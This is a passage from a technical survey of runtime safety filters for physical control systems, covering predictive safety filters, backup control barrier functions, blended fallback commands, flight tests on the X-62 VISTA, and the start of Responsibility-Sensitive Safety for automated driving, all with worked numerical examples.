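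Suppose N is 10, d is 2, β is 5 and λ is 4. The limit is 10 × 2 + 4 × 5 = 40. From some state, the best route into the region costs 45, and the last M steps would cost 3 before weighting. The total is 45 + 4 × 3 = 57, which is over the limit, so the theorem does not cover this state. If λ is 13, the total is 84 and the limit is 85, so the theorem covers the state. Perez and colleagues prove that a large enough λ covers any state from which N commands can bring the plant into a chosen neighbourhood of the target.

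The fallback still has a role in the analysis, though not in the optimisation problem. To calculate α and the necessary M explicitly, engineers can use bounds from a stabilising controller known to work near the target, which is in effect a terminal controller. These results also assume that the cost is lowest at a resting state, so they do not cover a planner whose cost is lowest when moving at 20 metres per second towards a wall.

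### Predictive safety filters

A planner that can always find a safe plan can also supervise another controller. *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) uses this idea to protect a plant while a reinforcement learning algorithm experiments on it. The algorithm proposes a command, and a filter looks for an N-step plan that satisfies the constraints, ends in a terminal set and starts with a command as close as possible to the proposed one. If such a plan can start with the proposed command, the filter lets it through unchanged. The rest of the plan only has to be safe, so the filter doesn't depend on the task. Wabersich and Zeilinger suggest that the same filter could overrule a student driver.

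If the advanced controller commands a constant 20 metres per second with a gap of 40 metres and half-second steps, the filter brakes at about 1.9 metres per second squared, just enough to leave the car able to stop. A classic Simplex module would switch to full braking at 6 metres per second squared for at least that step.

Wabersich and Zeilinger require less of the terminal set than the shift argument does. From any state in the set, the terminal controller must keep the plant within its constraints, but the plant may leave the set. The appended command can therefore take the plan outside the set, so the filter may find no N-step plan even though it had one a step earlier. It then looks for a plan of N − 1 steps, which must exist because the rest of the last plan is one. If the N-step search also fails at the next step, the filter looks for a plan of N − 2 steps, and so on. If the horizon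 shrinks to zero, the plant is in the terminal set and the terminal controller takes over.

For a plant whose model comes from data, the filter plans with its best estimate and adds two protections. It lets plans visit only states and commands for which the model is accurate enough, and it tightens the constraints along the plan. At planned step i, it reduces each limit by the fraction

ε × (1 − √ρⁱ) / (1 − √ρ)

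Here ε sets the margin at the first step, and ρ, between 0 and 1, depends on how quickly feedback could correct a deviation from the plan. Faster correction means a smaller ρ and a margin that levels off sooner. For every ε, the theorem guarantees that if the model error is small enough and the filter finds a plan at the start, the plant satisfies all its constraints at all times with at least a chosen probability. That probability applies to the whole run, which is a much stronger guarantee than the same probability at each step.

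In the experiment, a learning algorithm has to swing a simulated pendulum from hanging to upright (180 degrees) with a weak motor. The angle must stay between −60 and 185 degrees, so the pendulum can overshoot by only 5 degrees. The model starts with a little data from around the hanging position. The terminal set contains the states within 30 degrees of hanging with a speed of at most 30 degrees per second, and the terminal controller switches the motor off. A command passes only if a plan exists to bring the pendulum back down within 20 steps, even when it is nearly upright. With ε at 0.02 and ρ at 0.99, the formula reduces the limits by 2 per cent at the first planned step and 38 per cent at the twentieth, so the plan has to end within about 19 degrees of hanging.

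The pendulum reached the upright position after eight attempts, or about 30 seconds of motion, without breaking a limit. The filter intervened less often as the model improved. Without the filter, the same learning algorithm broke the limits.

This demonstrates the mechanism on a plant with only two state variables. It does not test the probability in the theorem, which guarantees that a small enough model error exists but does not give its size. Wabersich and Zeilinger chose the margins by trial simulations. If the model is exact and the solver fails, the plant can follow the rest of the old plan. With model errors, the proof uses a hypothetical feedback controller that tracks the old plan to show that a shorter plan exists. The filter never runs that controller, so the solver has to find the shorter plan in time. An engineer who wanted a command ready in case the solver failed would also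 have to build the tracking controller.

The filter also depends on errors staying within the assumed bound. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, note that even small departures from the model assumptions can make the filter fail. They add a second planning problem with softened constraints, which always has a solution. That solution steers the plant back towards the states where the original filter works, and they prove that the plant converges to those states. They again test the method on numerical examples.

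Later work has applied the filters more widely, often with weaker guarantees. For linear plants, *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the filter as a quadratic program with a flat-sided terminal set and bases a learned filter on that structure. *A predictive modular approach to constraint satisfaction under uncertainty* (2025) applies a predictive filter to the continuous production of antibodies, where a separate module learns how large a margin to keep. The paper gives no stability proof and assumes that the filter's corrections will not destabilise the process.

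*Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) applies the idea to a full vehicle, a custom drive-by-wire car with a motor at each wheel, on a closed course. It trains neural networks beforehand to estimate the safe set, drawing 60 per cent of the training states from near the set's boundary, where a filter has to decide whether to intervene. It reports that this gives better filtering than uniform sampling, with fewer samples. But calculating the true safe set for this car is intractable, so the comparison treats another trained network's output as correct. The results therefore show how closely the smaller networks reproduce a better one, and the car's safety still depends on an unproven estimate.

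## Backup control barrier functions

A predictive safety filter computes a whole plan before it lets a command through. A control barrier function lets a filter judge the next command on its own, by how quickly that command would use up a safety margin. The margin, h, is a function of the state that is positive where the system is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The filter allows a command only if

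dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is a function that the designers choose. It is zero when h is zero and increases with h. If α(h) = h, in metres and seconds, a margin of 10 metres may shrink by up to 10 metres per second and a margin of 1 metre by only 1. At zero the margin may not shrink at all, so it can approach the limit but not cross it.

The barrier certificates described earlier each apply to one particular fallback. A control barrier function h restricts the command, so any controller can propose the command. In most vehicle models, dh/dt is a linear function of the command, so the filter can use a quadratic program to find the permitted command closest to the proposed one.

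### Why limits on the command make h hard to find

For the car, the obvious margin h is the gap to the wall. But the gap shrinks at the car's current speed, so the filter's acceleration command has no immediate effect on dh/dt. Some designs avoid this by assuming that the controller sets the speed directly. With α(h) = h, the filter would then allow 20 metres per second at a gap of 20 metres. To follow this rule as the gap closes, the car would have to brake at 20 metres per second squared, but its brakes deliver only 6, so it could follow the rule only below 6 metres per second. In the tutorial *Backup Control Barrier Functions*, Chen, Jankovic and colleagues (2021) accept that such shortcuts may work at low speeds but not for fast-moving plants in general.

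They call a function h valid only if, in every state where h ≥ 0, some command within the plant's limits satisfies the condition. Those states then form a controlled invariant set. Conversely, if the states with h ≥ 0 form a controlled invariant set, some choice of α makes h valid, provided that h and its rate of change are smooth enough. So finding a valid function amounts to finding a controlled invariant set, with all the difficulties described earlier.

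The car does have a valid function, the spare distance d − v² / 12. Under an acceleration of u, it changes at the rate

−v × (1 + u / 6)

which is zero under full braking. Suppose the car has 10 metres to spare at 20 metres per second. With α(h) = h, the spare distance may shrink by 10 metres per second, so the car must brake at 3 metres per second squared or harder. A steeper α lets it brake later. With α(h) = 10h, it may coast until it has only 2 metres to spare, which is also what the one-step check required at ten steps a second.

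### Growing a large set from a small one

Most plants have no formula like the spare distance. A backup control barrier function replaces the formula with a simulation of the fallback. Write φ_b(θ, x) for the state that the plant reaches if it starts at x and the fallback acts for θ seconds. Let h_b be a function that is zero or more in the backup set and negative outside it. For a chosen time T, the margin is

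h_I(x) = min { h_b(φ_b(T, x)), min over θ in [0, T] of h(φ_b(θ, x)) }

The first term shows whether the simulated path ends in the backup set, and the second is the smallest safety margin along that path. So h_I is zero or more exactly when the fallback keeps the plant safe for T seconds and leaves it in the backup set at the end.

The states with h_I ≥ 0 form a controlled invariant set if the backup set lies inside the safe set, the backup set is forward invariant under the fallback, and the fallback never exceeds the plant's limits. To prove this, take any state x with h_I(x) ≥ 0 and let the fallback act for s seconds, bringing the plant to a state y. Simulating the fallback from y gives the same path as simulating it from x, starting s seconds later. This path is safe until T seconds after x because the original simulation covered it. The plant is then in the backup set and stays there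 under the fallback, so the rest of the path is safe too. The simulation from y therefore also ends in the backup set, and h_I(y) ≥ 0. Since s was arbitrary, the fallback keeps h_I ≥ 0 forever.

The proof does not require T to be long, but T affects which states the set contains. Suppose the backup set consists of states where the car is stopped in front of the wall, and the fallback brakes at 6 metres per second squared. Braking for 2 seconds reduces the car's speed by 12 metres per second, so if T is 2 seconds, the set contains no states where the car is travelling faster than that.

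| Simulated time T | Highest speed in the set | Gap needed at that speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 6 m/s | 3 m |
| 2 s | 12 m/s | 12 m |
| 3 s | 18 m/s | 27 m |
| 3.5 s | 21 m/s | 36.75 m |

If T is 2 seconds, a car travelling at 20 metres per second is outside the set no matter how far away the wall is, because it cannot stop within that time. The predictive planner that had to end every plan at a standstill has the same limitation. If T covers the whole stop, the set contains every state from which the car can stop in time. Chen and colleagues show that the stopping-distance formula is this construction with full braking as the fallback. They also prove that a longer T never removes a state, so engineers can enlarge the set by simulating further ahead.

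### Choosing a command with a quadratic program

To use h_I in a filter, the software must compute how each possible command would change it. Because h_I is a minimum, it can have kinks, where it has no single rate of change, so the usual quadratic program applies the barrier condition separately to every simulated point and to h_b at the end of the simulation.

The software also needs a sensitivity matrix, which describes how a small change in each present variable would shift each simulated one. For example, if the car is travelling 1 metre per second faster now, it will be 2 metres further on after 2 seconds of braking. A plant with n variables requires n differential equations for the path and n² for the sensitivities, and the software has to solve them all again at every step. That makes 6 equations for the car, 72 for an aircraft model with eight variables and 182 for a drone model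 with thirteen.

Chen and colleagues prove that their program has a solution whenever h_I ≥ 0, if α suits the backup set, because the fallback's command always satisfies the constraints. They track each simulated point at a fixed clock time. If the plant follows the fallback for a moment, the simulated path does not change, so none of its margins shrink.

Other versions track the point a fixed delay ahead, and then the fallback's command can fail the test. Suppose the car is 36 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second, needs 33.3 metres to stop, and α(h) = h / 2. The point with zero delay is the car itself, whose gap is shrinking at 20 metres per second when the condition allows only 18. No command can change the car's speed instantly, so the program has no solution, even though the car can still brake in time.

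Cohen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Filtering with an Infinite Number of Constraints*, show the same failure in a simulated plant that must stay within 1 unit of a centre point. Their remedy is to multiply α by a factor and optimise that factor along with the command. In the car example, a factor of 2.2 is enough for full braking to satisfy the condition at every delay. They prove that a solution then exists throughout the set, provided that at its edge some command can increase every margin that has fallen to zero at once. A car whose fallback is full braking does not meet this requirement, because full braking only stops the spare distance from shrinking. Its engineers would have to base the set on a gentler fallback to keep some braking in reserve.

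A computer also cannot check every point on the simulated path. Cohen and colleagues prove that a finite number of points is enough if the software tightens each constraint by a small amount ε and spaces the points no further apart than

ε / (L_a + L_b × M)

Each constraint has a part that does not depend on the command and a part that multiplies it. L_a and L_b bound how quickly these two parts vary from point to point, and M bounds the size of the command. *Soft-Minimum and Soft-Maximum Barrier Functions for Safety with Actuation Constraints* (2023) shows that, at the sample times, the fallback keeps the state in a set built from sampled points. This result alone does not cover the times in between.

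Another problem is that the condition must hold at every instant, but a digital filter keeps each command constant for a fixed time step. Suppose the car has 1.5 metres to spare at 20 metres per second, and the designers chose α(h) = 20h. The condition allows the spare distance to shrink at 30 metres per second, which is the rate under full acceleration. If the filter allows full acceleration for a tenth of a second, the car uses up 3 metres and can no longer stop in time. Longer time steps therefore require a less steep α.

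### Mixing two commands

In October 2025, van Wijk and colleagues published a method that needs no optimisation software. It blends the two controllers' commands:

command = (1 − μ) × advanced command + μ × fallback command

The weight μ is the smallest number between 0 and 1 that satisfies all the constraints. Because μ is the only unknown, each constraint has the form a + b × μ ≥ 0, so μ is the largest value of −a / b among the constraints with positive b.

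Suppose the car has 10 metres to spare at 20 metres per second, the advanced controller commands full acceleration, and α(h) = h. The spare distance would shrink at 30 metres per second but is allowed to shrink at 10 at most, so a is −20. Switching completely to the fallback would improve the rate by 30, so b is 30. The fallback's weight is therefore 2/3, and the car brakes at 3 metres per second squared, as it would under the quadratic program.

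The method also needs fewer equations, 3n instead of n + n², because it tracks how the simulated path would shift under only two particular commands rather than its response to every possible change. For the aircraft model, it needs 24 equations instead of 72. However, one weight applies to all the inputs, so if an aircraft only needs a different roll rate to stay inside a boundary, the mixture also moves its pitch command towards the fallback's. Van Wijk and colleagues tested the method only in simulation.

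An earlier design avoids sensitivities altogether. Singletary, Swann and colleagues (2022), in *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones*, wanted a filter that would run on a 10-gram microcontroller, and they report that the quadratic program typically needs a desktop-class processor to keep up. Their filter simulates the fallback, calculates h_I and sets the fallback's weight directly:

λ = exp(−β × max{0, h_I})

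The constant β determines how late the fallback steps in. With β at 0.2 per metre and an advanced controller that commands full acceleration, the car would receive these commands:

| Spare distance | Weight on the fallback, λ | Command sent |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 0.02 | Accelerate at 2.8 m/s² |
| 10 m | 0.14 | Accelerate at 1.8 m/s² |
| 5 m | 0.37 | Brake at 0.3 m/s² |
| 2 m | 0.67 | Brake at 3.0 m/s² |
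| 0 m | 1 | Brake at 6 m/s² |

The state moves continuously, so it cannot leave the set without first reaching the edge, where h_I is zero. There the fallback has full control and keeps the plant in the set. Averaging two safe commands can be unsafe, as explained earlier, but here the averaging ends before the margin runs out. The mixture also stays within the plant's limits if both commands do and the allowed commands form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two allowed commands is also allowed.

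As with α, the proof assumes that the weight changes continuously. If β were 0.5 and the car had 1 metre to spare at 20 metres per second, one 0.1-second step would use up 1.2 metres. If the backup set contains only states in which the car has stopped completely, h_b is never above zero, so h_I is never above zero either and the fallback always has full control. Engineers therefore have to allow a small remaining speed in the backup set and scale the margins to suit.

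Evidence is mixed on whether blended filters produce smooth commands. Van Wijk and colleagues simulated one on a plant like the car and on an aircraft, with an advanced controller that kept pushing towards the limit. Both commands swung back and forth, and the aircraft rolled from side to side along the boundary. Singletary and colleagues' 2022 paper reports the reverse from a comparison of a blended filter and a quadratic program on a simulated pendulum. When the designers raised the gains to allow a faster approach to the boundary, the quadratic program oscillated and the blended filter did not. Each group tuned both filters itself and found that its own did better, so the difference may come from the tuning.

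However it is tuned, a blended filter cannot distinguish motion towards the boundary from motion along it, as a quadratic program can. Its output depends only on the margin, so when the margin is small, it reduces the advanced controller's influence over both. The 2022 paper describes this weakness as unimportant for keeping a drone inside a box, but predicts that it will matter for avoiding other drones in a race.

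### From a racing drone to a fighter jet

The drone's safe set was a box of airspace, and its fallback made it stop and hover. The fallback also pushed the drone inward when it was near a wall, because an earlier version of the filter, run only in simulation, tended to get stuck at the boundary when the model was wrong. In outdoor flights with a human pilot, the drone stopped from over 100 kilometres per hour without crossing a vertical boundary.

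Singletary and colleagues then put such a filter, called Guardrails, on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 fighter that the US Air Force modified to test control software. They flew it five times from Edwards Air Force Base between 9 and 20 September 2024 and published the results in 2026. To their knowledge, no one had used a control barrier function on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft before. The advanced controller was a human pilot, whom they told to try to break the limits. The fallback was a level 180-degree turn.

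They completed all 14 planned test points. In the altitude test, the software imposed a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet, and the aircraft started just below 21,000 feet. The pilot pushed against the ceiling for a while and then against the floor, and the aircraft stayed between them. The fallback's weight never reached 1, so the pilot always kept some control, and the weight fell quickly when the pilot steered away from a limit.

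In the boundary test, the pilot flew straight at the edge of the permitted airspace, and the filter banked the aircraft until it was flying parallel to the edge. For about 25 seconds the pilot commanded hard rolls towards the forbidden side, and the filter, with a weight close to 1, reduced them to small ones. Later tests combined the limits. In one, the filter banked the aircraft to 75 degrees. A level turn at that angle requires 3.9 g, just under the 4 g limit that the software also enforced. The longest test lasted ten minutes, with repeated attempts to break the boundary, floor and load limits. The aircraft never crossed the boundary or the floor.

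The load limits were 0.2 to 4 g, and the aircraft exceeded them by fractions of a g. This test was less relevant to barrier functions than the others, because the software kept load commands within the limits without simulating the fallback. That would have been enough if the aircraft had approached each commanded load without overshooting, as the model assumed, but the real response was more complicated. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding a margin, or treating the load as part of the state with a better model of the response.

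The altitude test revealed two more weaknesses. While the pilot was pushing down against the floor, the aircraft bounced gently for about 50 seconds because the weight kept rising and falling. Van Wijk and colleagues' simulations also showed oscillations. A larger weight near the limit would have damped the motion but left the pilot with less control, and Singletary and colleagues chose to preserve the pilot's control. The filter also began to intervene well above the floor, so the pilot lost some control in airspace that was still safe.

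The system passed all 14 tests, which is encouraging because the pilot was trying to make it fail, but 14 tests are too few to establish a low failure rate. If the tests were independent, a system that failed 19 per cent of the time would still pass all 14 about 5 per cent of the time. The advanced controller was also a human pilot in every test, although the aircraft can fly under an AI pilot.

### Which premises the flight paper establishes

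Guardrails relies on the theorem proved above and the argument for blending. Singletary and colleagues establish some of the theorem's premises for the aircraft. The safety functions, such as height above the floor, are smooth enough, and the software keeps the fallback's commands within the limits.

They assume that the backup set is forward invariant. The only backup set that the paper describes contains the states in which the aircraft has completed its 180-degree turn, which it expresses as

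h_b = ±(ψ − ψ*)

where ψ is the heading, ψ* is the heading at the end of the turn, and the sign depends on the direction of the turn. This set is not forward invariant as it stands. It includes an aircraft that has the right heading but is still banked back the other way, so that its heading leaves the set a moment later. It also includes an aircraft that is diving just above the floor. A normal turn would end almost level, so the fallback may never produce such states in practice. The paper offers the function only as an example and leaves out details of the controller, so the software on the aircraft may have used a stricter test. But without a proof for the set actually used, the guarantee covers T seconds of the fallback and not what follows.

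Van Wijk and colleagues show how such a proof can work for nearly the same eight-variable model. Their backup set consists of steady, level circles whose centres lie at least one turning radius, plus a margin, inside the boundary. On such a circle the bank angle, height and load stay constant and the centre does not move, so the aircraft never gets closer to the boundary than the margin. At their simulated speed of 200 metres per second and a bank of 45 degrees, the radius is about 4.1 kilometres. The proof covers only exact circles, which a simulated flight would almost never match. For practical use they suggest a slightly larger set around the circles, but do not prove that it is invariant.

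The drone's backup set, which contains the states inside the box with a speed below some small value, has a smaller defect. A drone at the edge of the box and drifting outwards leaves the set at once, even if its fallback is already pushing it back. The overshoot would be tiny, and a narrow margin around the edge would remove it, but the theorem does not apply without that margin.

The guarantee also depends on the model, which for the VISTA treats the aircraft as a point and leaves out wind and changes in speed. The radius of a turn grows with the square of the speed, so an aircraft flying 10 per cent faster than the model assumes needs a turn 21 per cent wider. Singletary and colleagues report rapid losses of speed in some tests and suggest adding limits on pitch and angle of attack to prevent them. They justify the simplified model with earlier results showing that filters designed on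 simple models can protect more complicated machines, but they do not work out what those results guarantee for this aircraft. Other researchers have begun to account for errors in the construction itself. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) covers unknown model parameters, and *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) covers errors in the estimated state.

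## How much freedom the fallback leaves the advanced controller

A design's permissiveness is how much of the safe set it leaves to the advanced controller, and for how much of the time. The filter on the X-62, for example, took some control away from the pilot in airspace that was still safe. The safety proofs do not depend on permissiveness, but a machine is of little use if its fallback constantly interrupts it.

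### Why fallbacks step in too early

At 20 metres per second, the car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared can wait until the wall is little more than 33.3 metres away. Many designs intervene much earlier, for one or more of these reasons:

- **A timid fallback.** The gentle one, which brakes at 4, needs 50 metres.
- **An under-estimated recoverable set.** Suppose the decision module looks up the required gap in a table with one entry for all speeds from 20 to 24 metres per second. The entry has to be safe for 24, so it is 48 metres, although the fallback can stop a slower car in much less.
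- **A margin for uncertainty.** Allowing for a slope of 0.3 metres per second squared raises the required gap to 35.1 metres.

Engineers can give the advanced controller more freedom by improving the fallback or using more computation, without weakening the guarantee. The safety margin protects against conditions that may occur, so they can reduce it only by learning more about the plant or its surroundings, through better sensors or models.

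One measure of permissiveness is the volume of the recoverable set. Among states with a speed of up to 20 metres per second and a gap of up to 50 metres, full braking recovers 78 per cent and the gentler fallback 67 per cent. Extending the range to gaps of up to 100 metres raises these figures to 89 and 83 per cent, so a volume means little unless the range of states is also given. The volume also includes states that the machine may never visit.

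Another measure is the share of time the advanced controller is in charge, which Musau and colleagues reported for their racing cars. This share depends partly on the advanced controller, because one that stays far from every limit is always in charge, however small the recoverable set is. The third measure is how well the machine does its task. A brief intervention can ruin a task, as when Sheikhi and colleagues' fallback kept pushing robots back to where they had started.

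### Proving more about the same fallback

Reachability analysis over-estimates where a plant can go, which makes some harmless states look dangerous. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that proves some of these states safe while the system runs. The design starts with a small proven region. When a command would take the plant outside it, the software calculates where the fallback would lead from the predicted state. The state is recoverable if every path enters the proven region, or returns to states the same calculation has already covered, without breaking a rule. If so, the software adds the newly covered states to the region and passes the command. It can reuse the proof when the plant returns to those states.

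Each proof starts from a box around the predicted state, so that it covers nearby states too. Larger boxes need fewer proofs, but a proof fails if any part of its box is unsafe or if the over-estimate is too large. Maderbacher and colleagues measured the effect on a simulated racing car whose fallback steers to the centre line and stops. Over 15,000 control cycles, or 7.5 laps, starting with no proven region, they got these results:

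| Box size | Successful proofs | Fallback interventions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2,945 | 123 |
| 0.5 | 1,329 | 142 |
| 0.75 | 1,133 | 189 |
| 1.0 | 803 | 268 |

In ten-lap runs on simplified versions of the Spielberg and Silverstone circuits, the first lap needed the most proofs. Later laps still needed about 40 each, because the car never returned to exactly the same position. An ordinary check took about 10 milliseconds and a proof took less than a second. If a proof takes longer than the control cycle, the fallback can act in the meantime, and the advanced controller benefits from the proof the next time it returns to that area.

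However much the region grows, the fallback still has to intervene sometimes. In another simulation, the system had to keep two connected water tanks from overflowing. When the advanced controller kept the inflow open, the software soon stopped finding new states it could prove safe. The fallback continued to close the valve because the tanks were nearly full.

Backup control barrier functions underestimate the recoverable set because the simulated fallback must reach the backup set within a fixed time. This is why a 2-second simulation limited the car to 12 metres per second. *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion* (Uzun and Daş, 2026) lets a simulation end in any state from which an earlier simulation has already reached the backup set. If the car has stored the states it passes through while braking from 12 metres per second, a 2-second simulation of braking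 from 20 can end at 8 metres per second, which is one of those states, instead of continuing until the car stops.

No later simulation will end in exactly a stored state, so the method surrounds points along the path with balls. It checks that the fallback takes the plant from every state in a ball into the next ball, that the plant cannot leave the chain in between, and that the last ball lies inside the backup set or an older ball. Uzun and Daş prove that the fallback then keeps the plant in the combined region and brings it to the backup set in finite time.

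In one simulation, a drone has to descend into a slot 1 metre wide, and its fallback controller makes it climb out and hover above the slot. With a 5-second horizon, the ordinary filter stopped the drone at a height of 8.64 metres. Adding three batches of stored balls lowered this limit to 5.33, 2.36 and then −0.49 metres, so the drone could reach its target at height zero.

An ordinary filter with a 10-second horizon also reached the target, so the fallback was already good enough. Using memory saved only a little computation compared with the longer horizon. Storing 6,229 balls raised the filter's calculation time from 0.6 to 1.1 milliseconds per step, while doubling the horizon raised the simulation time from 1.2 to 2.5 milliseconds. Uzun and Daş assume that their initial backup set meets the theorem's conditions and leave open how to limit the number of balls.

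### Improving and combining fallbacks

More proofs cannot help where the fallback would actually fail. When a proof on demand fails, Maderbacher and colleagues' software can try to repair the fallback by searching for a short sequence of commands that leads back to the proven region. In a small example, a value must stay between −3 and 8, but the fallback does nothing once the value reaches 5, so a rising value would exceed 8. The repair adds an instruction to move down for two steps when the value reaches 6, which extends the top of the proven region from 4 to 6. Another repair extends it to 8. On the racing circuits, ten laps with repairs took 4 hours of computing for Spielberg and 18 for Silverstone, so Maderbacher and colleagues recommend making repairs in a simulator beforehand.

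Chun, Mousavi and colleagues (2026), in *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability*, also search beforehand for a larger backup set and a controller k for it. The new set contains every state x where V(0, x) is at most some number γ, and V(t, x) is a polynomial found in the same search. From any of these states, k must steer the plant into the old backup set within a fixed time, using only allowed commands and staying inside the new set on the way. The old fallback then takes over, so the two controllers together make the new set forward invariant, as a backup set must be.

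The software tests these conditions with sums of squares, as in the search for barrier certificates. Because V and k multiply each other, it holds one fixed while it improves the other, and the set it finds may not be the largest possible.

One test plant behaves like a car that can accelerate or brake at 1 metre per second squared. With the original backup set and a 2-second horizon, a car moving at 1 metre per second needs a gap of 2 metres to count as safe, although full braking stops it in half a metre. With the enlarged set, the advanced controller kept control for longer. On a drone model with four state variables, the improvement was slight. Chun and colleagues plot the sets but give no volumes, so the size of the gain is hard to judge.

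Engineers can also use several fallbacks that work from different states. *SafeSpace* (Ong, van Wijk and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that a union of controlled invariant sets is itself controlled invariant. Every state in the union belongs to at least one of the sets, and that set's controller can keep the plant inside that set. A Simplex module can therefore pass a command if at least one fallback could recover from the next state. It records which one, so that the right fallback acts if the next command fails this check.

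Switching between the fallbacks during a recovery needs more care. If one fallback swerves left round an obstacle and the other swerves right, alternating between them steers the car into the obstacle, just as averaging them would. Before each switch, the module has to check that the new fallback can recover from the state in which it would take over. It also has to limit how often it switches, or the car might stay safe without ever completing its recovery.

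A filter's command should also change smoothly as the plant moves from one set to another. To allow this, Ong and colleagues impose a barrier condition for every set but let the optimiser relax the condition for any set whose margin is below the largest. The condition for the set with the largest margin always applies in full, so the largest margin never falls below zero. They prove this under the assumption that, wherever sets overlap, a single command can satisfy all their conditions. This assumption can fail for the two swerving fallbacks close to the obstacle, where no command keeps both routes around it open.

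The filter was tested on two simulated spacecraft with weak controls. One was a satellite that had to keep its heat shield within 80 degrees of a fixed direction. When it had to follow a path along the edge of that range, it reached the edge with five backup sets but not with one. The other spacecraft circled an asteroid and had to stay outside a debris field and within 1,225 metres of the asteroid's centre. With four backup sets built around circular orbits, it followed its intended elliptical orbit for much of the mission, and more closely than with one set. The software checks only sampled points on each simulated path, and the paper assumes that this is enough.

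### A delivery robot with two fallbacks

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, tested two fallbacks on a real wheeled robot that must stay within 1 metre of a planned path, as it would on a pavement. Both fallbacks steer towards a point further along the path and slow down for bends, but one has a target speed of 1 metre per second and the other 1.5.

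The engineers find each fallback's recoverable set in two stages. They first use contraction analysis to find where the fallback always brings neighbouring trajectories closer together. Following the path exactly is one of these trajectories, so a robot in that region converges to the path. The software looks for the largest ellipsoid it can find in which this holds for every path curvature. Like the ellipsoids in early Simplex designs, this ellipsoid omits many recoverable states.

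Reachability analysis then extends the ellipsoid. The software divides the states into cells and the possible curvatures into narrow ranges. For each combination, it calculates where the fallback could take the robot in 3.5 seconds. A cell is recoverable if the robot stays within a metre of the path and enters the ellipsoid. Otherwise, the software splits the cell and tries again, up to a fixed limit. Calculating 3.5 seconds is enough because the ellipsoid is already proven safe. The calculation took about 100 minutes per fallback on a laptop. It certified 752 cells at every curvature for the slow fallback and 664 for the fast one.

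While the robot drives, the decision module estimates the curvature of the path ahead and uses only the results for curvatures that might occur during a recovery. This reduces the margin for uncertainty, because a robot on a gentle bend doesn't have to allow for a sharp one. Jäger and colleagues require the state to be recoverable at each relevant curvature, but this doesn't prove their conclusion that the robot can also recover if the curvature changes on the way. Each calculation covers a single range of curvature, and halfway through a recovery on a left-hand bend, the robot may reach a state from which it could not recover on a right-hand one. A proof would have to let the curvature vary within each calculation.

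The module passes a command if either fallback could recover from the predicted state. During a recovery, it can switch from the slow fallback to the fast one after checking that the fast one can take over, but it can't switch back. The advanced controller regains control once the robot is inside the ellipsoid.

In a simulation that matched the model exactly, the path's curvature changed every few metres, and a fault reversed the advanced controller's steering for three seconds. Each design completed 1,000 runs with a check one step ahead, and no run broke the 1-metre limit.

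| Fallbacks | Advanced controller's speed | Mean deviation at takeover | Mean recovery time | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow only | 1.0 m/s | 0.41 m | 2.8 s | 0.98 m |
| Fast only | 1.5 m/s | 0.39 m | 2.3 s | 0.96 m |
| Both | 1.5 m/s | 0.44 m | 2.5 s | 0.97 m |

At the same speed, having both fallbacks let the advanced controller stray 12 per cent further before a fallback took over. This modest gain depends on an exact model. In a more realistic simulator, with wheel slip and noisy sensors, the one-step check let the robot stray more than 3 metres. Jäger and colleagues therefore made the module predict ten steps (half a second) ahead, which kept the robot within the limit in simulation.

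The ten-step check was not always enough when the real robot drove in circles of three sizes with random faults. Used alone, each fallback always kept the robot within the limit, over 86 interventions between them. With both available, the robot broke the limit in 3 of 43 interventions, by up to 11 centimetres. Jäger and colleagues trace the violations to switching directly to the fast fallback during a recovery. If combining the fallbacks made no difference, all three violations would fall in the combined runs about 4 per cent of the time, so chance is an unlikely but possible explanation. The model leaves out wheel slip, delays and limits on acceleration, so the robot may not have been where the module expected when the fast fallback took over.

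Only a 15-step check kept the robot within its one-metre limit in every set-up. The largest deviation was 0.68 metres, with the fast fallback alone, so the robot never used the last 0.32 metres it was allowed. With both fallbacks, the largest deviation was smaller, at 0.58 metres, so these tests do not confirm that combining them gives the advanced controller more room on real hardware.

Over 81,749 control cycles, the check took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, well within the 50 available. The slowest check took nearly 150 times as long as the average, a gap that Jäger and colleagues say needs a formal timing analysis.

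Finally, Jäger and colleagues replaced the advanced controller with a neural network they had trained to imitate a person driving the robot. They ran it three times on an urban test track with a 12-step check. Jumps in the path data triggered the fallback at the start and end of the track. Elsewhere, the network needed about one intervention per run. The longest lasted 1.05 seconds, and the robot never strayed more than 0.41 metres. They did not repeat the runs with a single fallback, so it is unclear how much of the network's freedom came from having two.

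## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for driving

In the distributed Simplex architecture, each robot relies on its neighbours' fallbacks as well as its own. An automated car cannot rely on human drivers in this way, because they have no verified fallback. If it allowed for everything they could physically do, it would hardly be able to move.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) limits what a car has to allow for. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) introduced it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* while at Mobileye, a developer of driver-assistance and automated driving systems. The model defines how far a car must stay from other road users and how it must react when it is too close, and that reaction is a fallback controller.

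### Never causing an accident

RSS aims to ensure that an automated car never causes an accident. No rule can guarantee that the car is never in one, because a car boxed in by traffic cannot stop other cars from driving into it. RSS turns the "duty of care" in tort law, the obligation to take reasonable care not to harm others, into formulas. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want the formulas to match how people interpret the law, allow driving that does not hold up traffic, and be quick for a computer to check.

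Their target for automated cars is one fatal accident per billion hours, the same as the aviation threshold mentioned earlier. Human drivers in the United States have about one per million hours. Testing a car for a billion hours at 30 miles per hour would take 30 billion miles. Even then, a car that averages exactly one fatal accident per billion hours would have about a 37 per cent chance of completing the test without one. The test would have to start again after any change to the planning software. Simulation has a similar problem, because a simulator that accurately predicts one program's accident rate may still miss the accidents of a new program whose odd manoeuvres confuse human drivers.

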